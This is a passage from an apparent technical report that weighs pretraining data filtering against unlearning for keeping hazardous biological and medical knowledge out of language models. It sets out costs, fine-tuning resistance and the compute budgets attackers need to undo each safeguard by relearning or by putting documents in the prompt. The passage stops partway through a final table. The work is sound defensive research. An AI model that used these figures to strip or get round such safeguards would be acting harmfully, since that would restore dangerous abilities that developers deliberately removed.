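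Scarce data can make the calculated penalty too low. The curve for undefended models assumes that a developer with more compute can also find more text. If a filter removes the only good text on some useful subject, D is fixed for that subject, and extra compute cannot reduce the b × D^(−β) term of the loss, however large the model becomes. Training repeatedly on the remaining text may help, but it is not the same as having new text. The Wikipedia experiment may have reached this limit. Its training steps add up to about 5.1 billion tokens from a collection of 3.7 billion, so the model went over some articles more than once unless padding made up the difference.

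Training details unrelated to safety can also shift the result. Roland and colleagues trained an undefended model with 200 million parameters in two ways, one using a mixture of subjects in each update and the other using only one kind of text in each update. The unmixed version had a penalty of 5% on general text and 24% on specialist subjects compared with the mixed version. Each figure comes from a single run, but the 5% is as large as SGTM's whole penalty on general knowledge. A defended model and its baseline must therefore use the same training procedure.

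The main uncertainty is whether these penalties hold for the models that developers most want to protect. Shilov and colleagues trained their Wikipedia model with about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, roughly 1/2,900 of the compute in O'Brien and colleagues' run. Biology also made up a larger share of its training text than weapons-related material would in a real training set. Roland and colleagues tested a related method, which adds small modules that a developer can switch off, on models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied the same family of techniques to a 32-billion-parameter model, but only in fine-tuning, so it does not measure the penalty for pretraining.

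The benefit could keep growing with model size, as the trend so far suggests, or it could start to shrink. Very capable models might need only the few examples that slip through a filter, as Rathi and Radford fear, or a few that a user supplies. The slowdown on the forget set would then shrink as models grew, even if the penalty on everything else stayed the same.

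## Adding the labour, money and delay that compute leaves out

Compute figures for filtering and unlearning leave out the labour of deciding what is dangerous, labelling examples of it, building the software and testing the result. They also leave out the delay to a release. For a model the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues trained, staff time can easily cost more than the filter's compute, and even more than the training run.

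### Costs that a FLOP count misses

| Cost | Falls more on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the hazard | Both equally | Either method needs a line between dangerous and useful knowledge |
| Expert labelling | Filtering, slightly | A filter has to recognise the subject in every kind of document |
| Checking the classifier | Filtering | Most unlearning methods have no classifier |
| Engineering | Depends on the method | Light unlearning is a short fine-tuning run, but robust unlearning can be harder to build than a filter |
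| Security around dangerous text | Filtering | The removed documents form a large collection |
| Failed experiments | Filtering | Testing a new filter fully takes a new training run |
| Evaluation | Unlearning | The knowledge may be hidden, so testers have to try to bring it back |
| Delay to release | Filtering, if the model already exists | Filtering then means training again |

Failed experiments do use FLOPs, but published overheads usually count only the method that worked. O'Brien and colleagues released models from four versions of the main training stage and eight versions of annealing. Based on token counts, these took about 68,000 GPU-hours, more than four times the 15,632 for a single run. In two of the annealing runs, they added synthetic documents full of false information about biological threats, hoping to make the filtered models harder to retrain. The documents did not help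 overall, and the two runs took about 2,800 GPU-hours, nearly as many as the filter.

A developer can test filters on smaller models, but those models may be too weak to show the ability that the filter targets. Rathi and Radford got no useful signal from medical exam questions on any model smaller than their largest. A developer can try light unlearning on the finished model in minutes.

The amount of security work depends on how much text a team must guard. The strictest filter removed about 35 million documents from the main training stage, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish them. An unlearning team has far less text to guard, but nearly all of it is about the dangerous subject.

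Evaluation took O'Brien and colleagues extra work even though they started with an existing test. They set aside 405 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions because three language models could all answer them correctly from the answer options alone. They also made a version without answer options, dropping 197 questions that made no sense in that form. Filtering and unlearning both need a sound test of this kind. Unlearning also needs repeated attacks on each candidate model. Lee and colleagues ran theirs at several learning rates and reported the most successful attack.

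### The expert work behind the WMDP papers

O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP questions as their definition of biological risk, so they did not have to write their own. They built their filter from the two sets of papers that came with the benchmark, 24,453 on the unwanted biology and 66,360 on general biology. The accounting for the filter does not include any of the work that went into the questions or the sets of papers.

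Li and colleagues began the benchmark with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions about knowledge close to those steps. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether it gave away anything sensitive, and lawyers helped review the whole set against US export controls. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. According to a copy of the project's update notes on Ecosyste.ms, the team dropped more biology questions after publication because feedback from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI suggested they had too little potential for misuse.

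Developing the 3,668 questions cost more than $200,000, or about $55 each. At $100 an hour, that pays for 33 minutes of writing and checking per question. Some contributors were academics whose salaries came from elsewhere, so the true cost was probably higher.

The $200,000 is for the questions, and the papers may have cost extra. The forget set includes the papers that Li and colleagues used to write the biology questions. It contains about 19 papers for every question in the final set, so the experts probably did not read them all closely. Spending five minutes on each paper would have taken about 2,000 hours and cost another $200,000 at the same rate. The retain set needed much less attention, because Li's team sampled papers from general biology and used keywords to exclude the dangerous topics. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub and kept passages that a language model rated at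 least 9 out of 10 for technical detail about attacks.

Unlearning researchers reuse the same expert work. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, takes its forget set from WMDP and uses Wikipedia text as its retain set. The expert labour is therefore no reason to prefer either method, as long as both start from these papers.

The papers also cover the hazard imperfectly. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning without a retain set, checked whether the forget set contained any long word from each correct answer. It found one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many matches were coincidental. A developer who needs reliable protection may have to pay for more expert work than the benchmark supplies.

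A good retain set takes labour too. Li and colleagues collected general biology papers for theirs, but used Wikipedia text instead because their unlearning method worked better with it. With the Wikipedia text, an early version of the method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on ordinary virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%. Preserving the model's knowledge of legitimate virology would have required more work on the examples or the method.

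### Does unlearning need only 0.01% of the labels?

Lee and colleagues say that UNDO needs labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering and retraining require labels for all of it. A filter must label every document, but a program assigns nearly all of those labels. The labelling therefore takes mostly compute, which the filter's FLOP count already includes.

The human contribution is a small sample. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on documents from three sources:

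| Source | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and other texts from the makers of WMDP | 74,272 | 37% |
| Copies of such texts that a language model had rewritten in other forms | 64,376 | 32% |
| Web documents that a language model had labelled | 59,536 | 30% |

The filter used about 94,000 documents from the makers of WMDP, including those set aside for testing. That is 0.02% of the 499 million training documents, close to the share that Lee and colleagues give for unlearning. People labelled a smaller share than this, because many of the documents were sorted by keyword.

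The 0.01% is a rough figure as well. The Korean forget set could have held up to 0.82 million tokens, which is 0.04% of the 2 billion pretraining tokens. The same set would be 0.00015% of a 550-billion-token collection. Labelling effort depends on the number and difficulty of the examples, so a developer should budget for the number of examples instead of a percentage of the training data.

Rathi and Radford needed even less human labelling, because language models labelled all 128,000 documents used to train and test the classifiers. People wrote the definition of medical content and chose the cut-offs for the token labels, mostly by looking at the results.

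Machine labelling is much cheaper than human labelling. If a person had labelled the 75,000 or so web documents that O'Brien and colleagues gave to Llama, at five minutes each, it would have taken 6,250 hours and cost $312,500 at $50 an hour. Llama used 4.45 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or about 125 GPU-hours on H100s at 10% of rated speed, which would cost about $375 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. An expert would still have to check a sample of the labels, but checking 1,000 documents at the same pace would take only 83 hours.

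Unlearning saves labour in one respect. The developer needs no classifier that works on the whole web, so nobody has to collect varied examples, set a threshold or look for kinds of text the classifier misses. The failure of Chen and colleagues' two-step filter suggests that this checking matters.

### How good the labels have to be

Better labels take more expert time, and Rathi and Radford tested how much they improve a filter. Their best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels 11% of the time. They flipped some of its decisions at random, trained models on the resulting data and measured the compute slowdown on medical text. If a is the classifier's accuracy and r is the share of decisions flipped, then

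error rate = (1 − a) × (1 − r) + a × r

With an accuracy of 89% and 10% of decisions flipped, the error rate is 0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.1, or about 19%. The first term is the share of decisions that were wrong and not flipped, and the second is the share that were correct until they were flipped.

As errors rose from a low level, the slowdown fell sharply at first and then levelled off. Correcting labels is therefore worth most when the classifier is already good. But real mistakes are less random than these. A classifier that consistently misses one laboratory technique could leave a model able to perform it, even if the overall error rate is low.

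A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it removes more of the dangerous text, along with more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better as models grew, because larger models could learn the wanted subjects from the text that remained. Lowering the threshold also raised the loss on those subjects. The developer spends less on labelling but gets a less capable model, and the compute penalty can measure that drop in ability.

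Less detailed labels may also be enough. Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of the sentence or document it came from. The token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse. Models trained on the filtered data were also slightly worse, and the gap widened with model size.

They then tested whether a large classifier could outperform the small one that labelled its training text. The small classifier was a pair of models with 13 million parameters. The larger classifier did better than the small one on individual tokens but consistently worse on whole documents. A team building a document filter like O'Brien and colleagues' should therefore not expect a bigger classifier to make up for weak labels, and may need to spend more on experts.

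All these results concern medicine, a subject that general-purpose language models already know well. Labels for a specialised weapons subject may need more correction.

### What it would cost to pay for all the text

People also wrote the training data, mostly without payment from the developer. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what paying them would have cost. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, the text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. For DeepSeek-V3, it would have cost about 6,000 times as much.

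These estimates are deliberately low because they exclude time for thought and research. The same method would put the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing.

At three words for every four tokens, the 550 billion tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' training run would cost about $880 million to write. That is a measure of the labour that goes uncounted in ordinary training, but it belongs in the baseline and hardly affects the choice between filtering and unlearning, because both start from the same text.

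Labelling all the text by hand would add a real cost to filtering, but no practical filter needs it. At 250 words a minute, reading 550 billion tokens would take about 27 million hours. Kandpal and Raffel cite pay of roughly $1 to $50 an hour for data labelling. Even at their figure of $3.85, the reading would cost over $100 million, about 2,000 times the cost of the training run at $3 per GPU-hour. Lee and colleagues call full labelling infeasible, which is true of labelling by hand.

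### Implementation complexity

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the safety tax by implementation complexity as well as lost ability, because developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits their existing training process. The paper's method adds synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data. It lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points but needed no new training algorithm.

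Complexity has no standard unit, but staff hours are a reasonable substitute if they cover both building a method and repeating it for each new model. By that measure, a document filter is fairly simple because it runs before training and does not change the training program. By contrast, token filtering changes how the program calculates the loss, SGTM changes which parameters learn from each text, and UNDO requires running a teacher model alongside the student.

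A method's complexity can lead researchers to leave it out of a comparison. O'Brien and colleagues excluded TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, from their tests because it required a lot of compute and was delicate. Earlier studies had also found that TAR resisted attacks poorly and damaged the model's other abilities.

Even light unlearning can need tuning for each model. Li and colleagues searched over the layer to change, the number of updates and the weight on the retain set. In the early version of their method, they chose a retain-set weight of 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B, a larger open model. Each trial takes little compute, but someone has to run the search and judge the results.

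### A total in money

Money puts compute, labour and delay on one scale:

total cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour + staff hours × cost per hour + days of delay × cost per day

The GPU-hours should be the hours the developer pays for. Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 H100-hours per run for a model of the same size as the one O'Brien and colleagues trained, and on about as much text. That is 28% more than the 15,632 hours calculated from average processor speed. Some of the difference may come from the longer passages that Tice's team used late in training, and some from lost time.

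The table applies the formula to filtering before a first training run. The 15,632 GPU-hours for training and 2,880 for filtering come from O'Brien and colleagues. Everything else is an assumption, including the price of $3 per H100-hour. The frontier run uses 100 million H100-hours over 90 days, and its filter takes 0.1% as many hours as training. That assumes a somewhat more efficient filter than O'Brien's, which would take about 0.18% for a 700-billion-parameter model. Delay counts only the rent on processors that sit idle while the developer prepares the data.

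| Item | Small run | Frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $47,000 | $300 million |
| Filter compute | $8,600 | $300,000 |
| Staff | 1,000 hours at $100: $100,000 | 20,000 hours at $200: $4 million |
| Delay | 1.5 days at $9,200: $14,000 | 7 days at $3.3 million: $23 million |
| Total for the safety measure | $122,000 | $28 million |
| Staff cost as a share of training cost | 213% | 1.3% |

In the small run, staff cost nearly 12 times as much as the filter's compute. Labour becomes the larger cost after 86 hours, or about two weeks of one person's time, so the exact number of hours hardly matters. If GPUs cost twice as much, the threshold would be 173 hours. The estimate of staff hours is also based on the WMDP papers being available free. A developer who had to commission comparable questions for another subject could pay another $200,000, more than four times the cost of the training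 run.

In the frontier run, labour is a small share of the training cost, but it costs about 13 times as much as the filter's compute. The number of experts needed depends mainly on how hard the subject is, so it grows much more slowly than the size of the training run. Even 100,000 staff hours would cost $20 million, or less than 7% of the training cost.

Delay is the largest item in the frontier run and the easiest to avoid. Finishing the filter while the processors are doing other work would save the full $23 million. A last-minute problem with the classifier, however, could cost more than all the labour.

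Labour makes up almost all the cost of light unlearning. At the training speed O'Brien and colleagues measured, one run on the small model takes about three minutes on an H100 and costs 15 cents. A hundred trial runs cost $15, the same as nine minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

Filtering costs more when a developer finds the dangerous ability after training, because the developer has to train the model again. The second run costs another $47,000 and takes five days for the small model, compared with $300 million and 90 days for the frontier model. The processors are busy during those 90 days, so the cost of delay is now the income the developer loses by releasing late. At an assumed $1 million a day, that adds $90 million.

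## Comparing methods at the same level of protection

Light unlearning uses much less compute than filtering, but it also takes much less fine-tuning to undo. A developer should therefore decide how much protection a model needs, then compare the compute used by the methods that provide it.

Suppose a developer wants a model to withstand fine-tuning on 50 million tokens of dangerous text. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned models to restore their knowledge of biology, a model unlearned with RMU regained it after 13 million tokens, while the filtered models took at least 85 million. If the same held for weapons knowledge, RMU would fail the requirement however little compute it used. Dividing compute by tokens of protection would hide this failure. RMU would have the lowest ratio because it uses almost no compute, but there is no evidence that running it several times would multiply the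 protection.

### Measuring fine-tuning resistance

Most recent studies measure resistance against an undefended model of the same size:

fine-tuning resistance = tokens of further training on the removed subject until the model's loss on that subject falls to the undefended model's loss

The measured value is an upper limit on what a skilled attacker would need, because a better attack might take fewer tokens.

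A model's loss before the attack poorly predicts how well it will resist. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the largest RMU model started with a loss of 10.73 on medical text, about three times that of a model trained with token filtering. The RMU model's loss dropped steeply within a couple of steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered model's fell gradually.

Glarou and Jaggi found a similar mismatch when they compared two versions of DETER, their method for suppressing a subject during pretraining. In models with 224 million parameters, the version with the higher starting loss on medical text gave weaker protection. It raised the loss by 25.2 and took 2.5 times as many tokens to undo as filtering alone. The other version raised the loss by 8.1 and took 3.4 times as many tokens to undo as filtering alone.

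### Filtering against unlearning

Shilov and colleagues tested four safeguards on their Wikipedia model:

| Safeguard | Biology tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter (biology articles only) | 85 million |
| Strict filter (also medicine, chemistry and environment) | 92 million |
| SGTM (gradient masking) | 92 million |

RMU was clearly the weakest, and the other three methods are too close to rank with confidence. SGTM's slightly worse general ability may also explain part of its result, since a less capable model can be slower to learn anything. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the SGTM model relearned biology at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one.

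Rathi and Radford compared RMU with three kinds of filtering on models of 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as the subject to remove. Undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. It took 3 times as many when the medical tokens stayed in the text but the model wasn't trained to predict them, and 13 times as many when they were replaced with a placeholder. As models grew, undoing each method took a smaller share of pretraining compute, and that share fell fastest for RMU.

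The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood roughly 300 million tokens. This figure is best treated as a minimum because the test ended before the safeguard failed. The test also measured accuracy on biology questions instead of loss.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered models' answers about biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a light form of unlearning that moves a model's activations on dangerous text away from their original pattern. Someone adapting a published model for a harmless purpose could therefore remove a light safeguard by accident.

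### Adding suppression to filtering

Filtering withholds text about a subject but does not train the model to be bad at it. In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi added suppression steps that used the removed documents that were most clearly medical as negative examples.

The table gives the number of tokens from PubMed, a collection of medical papers, that it took to undo each safeguard:

| Model parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
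|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, DETER took about 20 times as many tokens to undo as filtering alone. The figures are averages of three fine-tuning runs, but Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so the figures do not capture variation between pretraining runs.

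The timing of the suppression seems to matter a lot. Glarou and Jaggi also raised the loss on the same medical documents after pretraining, while holding the model's outputs on other text steady. At 521 million parameters, undoing this later suppression took only 1.06 times as many tokens as undoing filtering, compared with 13.5 times for DETER.

DETER's compute overhead is 2% with one suppression step per 50 ordinary steps and equal batch sizes, or 2.7% for variants that also run a reference model. These figures exclude the filter's own compute. DETER also keeps a second set of running statistics about past gradients, which adds a third to a half to the memory needed for the model and the data structures used to train it.

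The largest model trained on about 20.6 billion tokens, and the suppression steps processed roughly 410 million more. These steps increased the training an attacker needed to restore the ability by 2 million tokens. The developer therefore trained on about 200 extra tokens for each extra token the attacker needed. The developer does this extra training only once, and so do attackers, because one who has restored the ability can share the new weights.

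DETER also affected neighbouring knowledge. In the largest models, filtering raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44, DETER by 0.59, token filtering by 1.01 and RMU by 1.13. Starting suppression later in training gave more resistance but hurt biology more. At 521 million parameters, starting 60% of the way through training increased the advantage over filtering from 13.5 to 16 times, but it also increased the added biology loss from 0.70 to 1.02.

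### Why the studies disagree about RMU

RMU comes out behind document filtering in two of the studies and ahead of it in the third:

| Study | Model that RMU started from | Filtering's resistance divided by RMU's |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Apparently unfiltered | 6.5 (weak filter), 7 (strict filter) |
| Rathi and Radford | Apparently unfiltered | 1.5 (documents), 13 (token removal) |
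| Glarou and Jaggi | Already filtered | 0.7 (documents), 1.5 (tokens) |

These findings are compatible, and they differ mainly because of the starting model. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already trained on filtered text, so their result measures what RMU adds to filtering, which is an increase in resistance of about half. In the other two comparisons, RMU replaced filtering and performed poorly.

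The strength of the filters also differed. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of all tokens, enough to catch 99% of medical documents in a test. Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall. With that kind of threshold, Glarou and Jaggi's classifier would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data. Their stricter document filter left less for token filtering to improve on, which may be why token filtering gained only a factor of 2.2 over document filtering in their largest models, compared with nearly 9 in Rathi and Radford's.

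RMU's settings may have mattered too. Glarou and Jaggi tuned them at each model size, choosing those that gave the most resistance among models of broadly similar general ability. Rathi and Radford used the same settings at every size, which could have made RMU look weaker than it is.

Undoing a filter took 85 million tokens in Shilov and colleagues' study and 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's. The test text probably accounts for much of the gap. Shilov and colleagues trained, attacked and tested their models on Wikipedia, so a filtered model had to learn biology to catch up. Glarou and Jaggi trained on educational web pages but attacked and tested on PubMed, where a model can lower its loss partly by learning the style of medical papers. The undefended model had seen little of that style.

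Their results on medical questions support this explanation. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on the correct answers was 1.37 above the undefended model's before fine-tuning. Once its PubMed loss had reached the undefended model's, the gap on the questions was 1.54, so it had caught up on the text without getting any better at answering questions. The DETER model's gap shrank from 5.33 to 2.32 but was still larger than the filtered model's. A developer should therefore measure resistance on the ability itself as well as on text, and should not compare token counts from different studies.

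### The attacker's budget as a share of pretraining

Dividing the number of tokens the attacker trains on by the number of pretraining tokens gives the attacker's compute as a share of the developer's, since both train the same model at about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token.

| Safeguard | Tokens to undo it | Pretraining tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, RMU | 13 million | 3.7 billion | 0.35% |
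| Shilov and colleagues, strict filter or SGTM | 92 million | 3.7 billion | 2.5% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter | 0.10 million | 20.6 billion | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | 2.09 million | 20.6 billion | 0.010% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filter | More than 305 million | 550 billion | More than 0.055% |

The shares for Shilov and colleagues count only biology text. Their fine-tuning also included other text, so the true compute was higher.

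Some of these compute budgets are tiny. At full rated speed, an A100 would take about two seconds to undo the document filter in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, and about 41 seconds to undo DETER. A 20-fold improvement can still leave a safeguard that almost anyone has enough compute to remove.

From the smallest model to the largest, the tokens needed to undo DETER rose more than fivefold, but pretraining grew about ninefold. As a share of pretraining, the tokens needed to undo DETER therefore fell from 0.017% to 0.010%, though not steadily. The document filter's share fell about twelvefold.

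An attacker may find suitable text harder to get than compute. The papers in O'Brien and colleagues' attack set average about 6,200 tokens each, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 335. Collecting 335 papers would be easy for medicine, but perhaps not for a narrow weapons subject with little public literature.

### Plotting protection against compute

Lee and colleagues put protection and compute on one graph for UNDO, their method of unlearning followed by distillation. They measured protection with an index that compares models after the same relearning attack:

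robustness index = (P of UNDO − P of unlearning only) ÷ (P of filtered retraining − P of unlearning only)

P is performance on the removed ability after the attack. Suppose that after the attack an unlearned model reaches 80% accuracy, a filtered one 20% and an UNDO model 35%. The index is (35 − 80) ÷ (20 − 80) = 0.75, so UNDO provides three-quarters of the improvement that filtered retraining would. The formula also works with loss, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

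Their graph plots the index against the retraining ratio, counted in training steps. Each noise setting gives one point, with error bars from five runs. The index rises steeply at first in the arithmetic task, while in the language task it follows a nearly straight line. A developer removing something that behaves like arithmetic could therefore get much of the protection using a modest share of the compute.

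The index has two weaknesses. It depends on the length of the attack, because enough fine-tuning restores every model and brings both the top and bottom of the fraction towards zero. It also assumes that filtered retraining resists better than unlearning, but in Glarou and Jaggi's study, RMU applied on top of filtering slightly outperformed filtering alone. With token counts in place of P, DETER's index is (2.09 − 0.15) ÷ (0.10 − 0.15), or about −39, which is meaningless.

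Plotting tokens directly avoids the second problem. A developer can make a useful graph as follows:

1. Put the extra compute on the horizontal axis, as a share of one stated baseline.
2. Put fine-tuning resistance on the vertical axis, on a logarithmic scale.
3. Mark a result like O'Brien and colleagues' with an upward arrow, because the true value is higher than the tested one.
4. Draw a horizontal line at the protection the model needs. The leftmost point on or above the line is the method that uses the least compute.

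All the points should come from one study, or at least from the same subject, model size and attack. The extra compute should also include the compute equivalent of any lost ability. The figures for Glarou and Jaggi's largest models show how much this matters:

| Method | Resistance | Extra compute beyond filtering | Rise in general loss over filtering | Compute penalty from that rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
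| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | At most 4.7% | 0.08 | 23–41% |
| DETER | 2.09 million tokens | 2% | 0.03 | 9–18% |

The 4.7% comes from the earlier formula for RMU, since Glarou and Jaggi gave it as many medical tokens as DETER plus an equal amount of other text. The penalties assume a general loss of about 3 and an exponent of 0.05 to 0.1 in the curve relating loss to compute. They are rough, because the paper rounds losses to two decimal places and each model comes from a single pretraining run. Still, the ability DETER loses is probably equivalent to several times the compute used by its extra steps. DETER does much better than RMU in every column, but a developer for whom 0.10 million tokens of resistance is enough needs neither method.

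The choice of retained subjects can also change where the points fall on the graph. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the strict filter and SGTM had equal resistance, but which had the lower compute cost depended on the subject. A developer may therefore need a separate graph for each group of subjects.

### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

Fine-tuning resistance measures how hard it is to put knowledge back into a model's parameters. An attacker can also put the knowledge in the prompt by pasting in a document or connecting the model to a search tool. Filtering does little against this, because a filtered model can still use information in its prompt.

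O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could use information supplied in the prompt, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of papers about the unwanted biology. When the prompt included the abstract with the answer, filtered models did well. Models with circuit breaking did not, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes any text on the subject. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share filtering's weakness, which is that the model can still use unwanted information when the prompt supplies it.

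Filtering and circuit breaking therefore defend against different attacks, and O'Brien and colleagues got the best overall results by combining them. The combination also resisted prompts containing example questions and answers better than filtering alone. Adding circuit breaking to filtering should take little extra compute, because it is a short fine-tuning run that trains only small added modules.

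The type of filter can affect how well a later safeguard works. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the undefended model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who plans to add refusal training might therefore prefer token filtering even if both filters protected equally well against fine-tuning.

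No combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text in the prompt. Fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaking, and the text in the prompt replaced the information that filtering had removed from the training data. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, an attacker who can find a document can usually read it without a model's help. The attack is more dangerous if the model can explain or combine material that the attacker would not understand alone.

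For a model with private weights, the same weakness can be useful. The developer can give vetted biologists a filtered model connected to a database of the removed material, and keep the database from everyone else.

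## Using the figures to choose between filtering and unlearning

Before training a model, a developer can pay for a filter now, or wait and pay to remove a dangerous ability later if one turns up. Let f be the filter's overhead, d the compute for robust removal after training, and p the chance that the developer will need that removal. Both f and d are shares of the ordinary training run. Filtering costs f whatever happens, and waiting costs p × d on average. On compute alone, the developer should therefore filter first when

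f < p × d, or equivalently p > f ÷ d

The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built gives f = 0.83%, and the corrected UNDO figures for arithmetic give d = 80–107%, so the threshold for p is about 1%. In GPU-hours, the same filter had an overhead of 18%, which raises the threshold to 17–23%. This range assumes that distillation keeps the processors as busy as training does, so that d is about the same in both units. Values of d above about 101% have little practical meaning, because filtering the data and training again would then take less compute.

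### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the filter covers the hazard that later turns up. If it does so only with probability q, filtering first costs f + p × (1 − q) × d on average, and the condition becomes

f < p × q × d

A filter for biological weapons has a q of almost zero against a hazard in an unrelated field, however little compute it takes. A filter that covers the right subject but works badly also has a lower q.

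The rule also ignores lost ability. If the filter makes the model worse at subjects the developer wants to keep, f should include the compute penalty for that loss.

| Assumption | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| Filter overhead of 0.83%, as measured in FLOPs | 0.8–1.0% |
| The same, with a 50% chance that the filter covers the hazard | 1.6–2.1% |
| The same as the first row, plus a 5% compute penalty on retained abilities | 5.4–7.3% |
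| Filter overhead of 18%, as measured in GPU-hours | 17–23% |

Finally, d has to be the compute for unlearning that protects as well as the filter does. If a developer used 0.0004% for d, the figure for light unlearning, f ÷ d would exceed 2,000, implying that filtering is never worth its compute. That conclusion is right only where light unlearning protects well enough.

A developer may also need more protection than filtering gives. DETER, Glarou and Jaggi's method, works only during pretraining, so a developer who did not plan for it has to pretrain again to use it. Adding DETER's 2% to the filter brings f to about 2.8%, d to about 103% and the threshold to just under 3%.

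When costs are measured in money, the threshold depends on the size of the run. Under the earlier assumptions about labour and delay, filtering costs $28 million for the frontier run, and a second run with a filter costs about $394 million, including income lost to the delay. The threshold is therefore about 7%, or 1% if the developer avoids leaving processors idle. For the small run it is about 72%, because most of the cost is staff time, which a developer who waits may never have to pay for.

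### Sharing a filter among models

If a developer trains n equal models on the same filtered text and would have to repair all of them, the condition is

f < n × p × d

If ten models share the filter, the threshold falls to about 0.1% in FLOPs, or 2% in GPU-hours. But if nine of them are no longer in use when someone finds the hazard, the developer has only one to repair, and the threshold is the same as for a single model.

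More often, a developer reuses the classifier on new text and saves the compute for building it, which was about 70% of the total overhead for O'Brien and colleagues. The remaining overhead is 0.25%, which is within the 0.2–0.3% range for the threshold.

OpenAI has reused a filter in this way. In August 2025 it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. It reports that it filtered their training data with the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from GPT-4o, an earlier model. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the company also cut several biology datasets by about half, which needs no classifier. However, an old filter may miss newer techniques, so q can fall each time a developer reuses one.

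### Repeated attempts

A first attempt at either method may fail. In the discussion under Lee and colleagues' post, a co-author argued that this favours unlearning, because a developer can repeat the unlearning step until the model behaves as intended and only then distil it. A hundred such attempts take about 0.04% of the compute used to train a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas a filter tested at full size needs another full training run after every change.

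The commenter who had questioned UNDO's advantages was not convinced. A classifier is small, so a developer can retrain it many times and check it on labelled documents without training a language model. He also doubted that a developer could learn much from quick tests of an unlearned model. Light unlearning is shallow, and a model that fails to help with a weapon may still make good predictions on some of the relevant pretraining text, and the student would learn from those predictions. The developer would therefore have to check the model on that text, and the commenter expected this to be about as informative as checking a classifier on it. That expectation depends on his untested guess that RMU works much like a filter. The author added that checking a classifier one document at a time would not expose a dangerous ability that a model pieces together from harmless-looking texts.

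Small trial models make filters much less expensive to test. Rathi and Radford compared filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens by training models with 521 million parameters, each of which took about 8% of the compute of their largest model. For bigger runs the share is smaller. A trial model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs:

| Final model | One trial | Ten trials |
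|---|---|---|
| 6.86 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 0.5% | 5% |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.02% | 0.2% |

For the smaller project, ten trials would therefore use more compute than the filter itself. Models of this size are too small to exhibit most dangerous abilities, so the developer would have to compare filters by the models' loss on the removed subject and accept some risk that the ranking changes in the final model.

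Robust unlearning is no easier to repeat than filtering. Only its first stage takes minutes. By the time a developer finds that the distilled student relearns too quickly, they have already used the 80–107%.

### Four cases

*Pristine Models* (2026), a study of image generators, recommends pretraining methods for material that a developer knows in advance it must restrict, and later removal for restrictions that arise afterwards. In one of its tests, an editing method called UCE damaged images of permitted subjects. These images scored 0.31 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.63 for the study's own pretraining method. For language models, the choice also depends on who will hold the weights.

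| Case | Choice | Figure that decides | Figure that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard known before training, public weights | Filter first | Overhead of 0.83–18%, against 80–107% for later removal | An attacker's full cost of undoing the filter |
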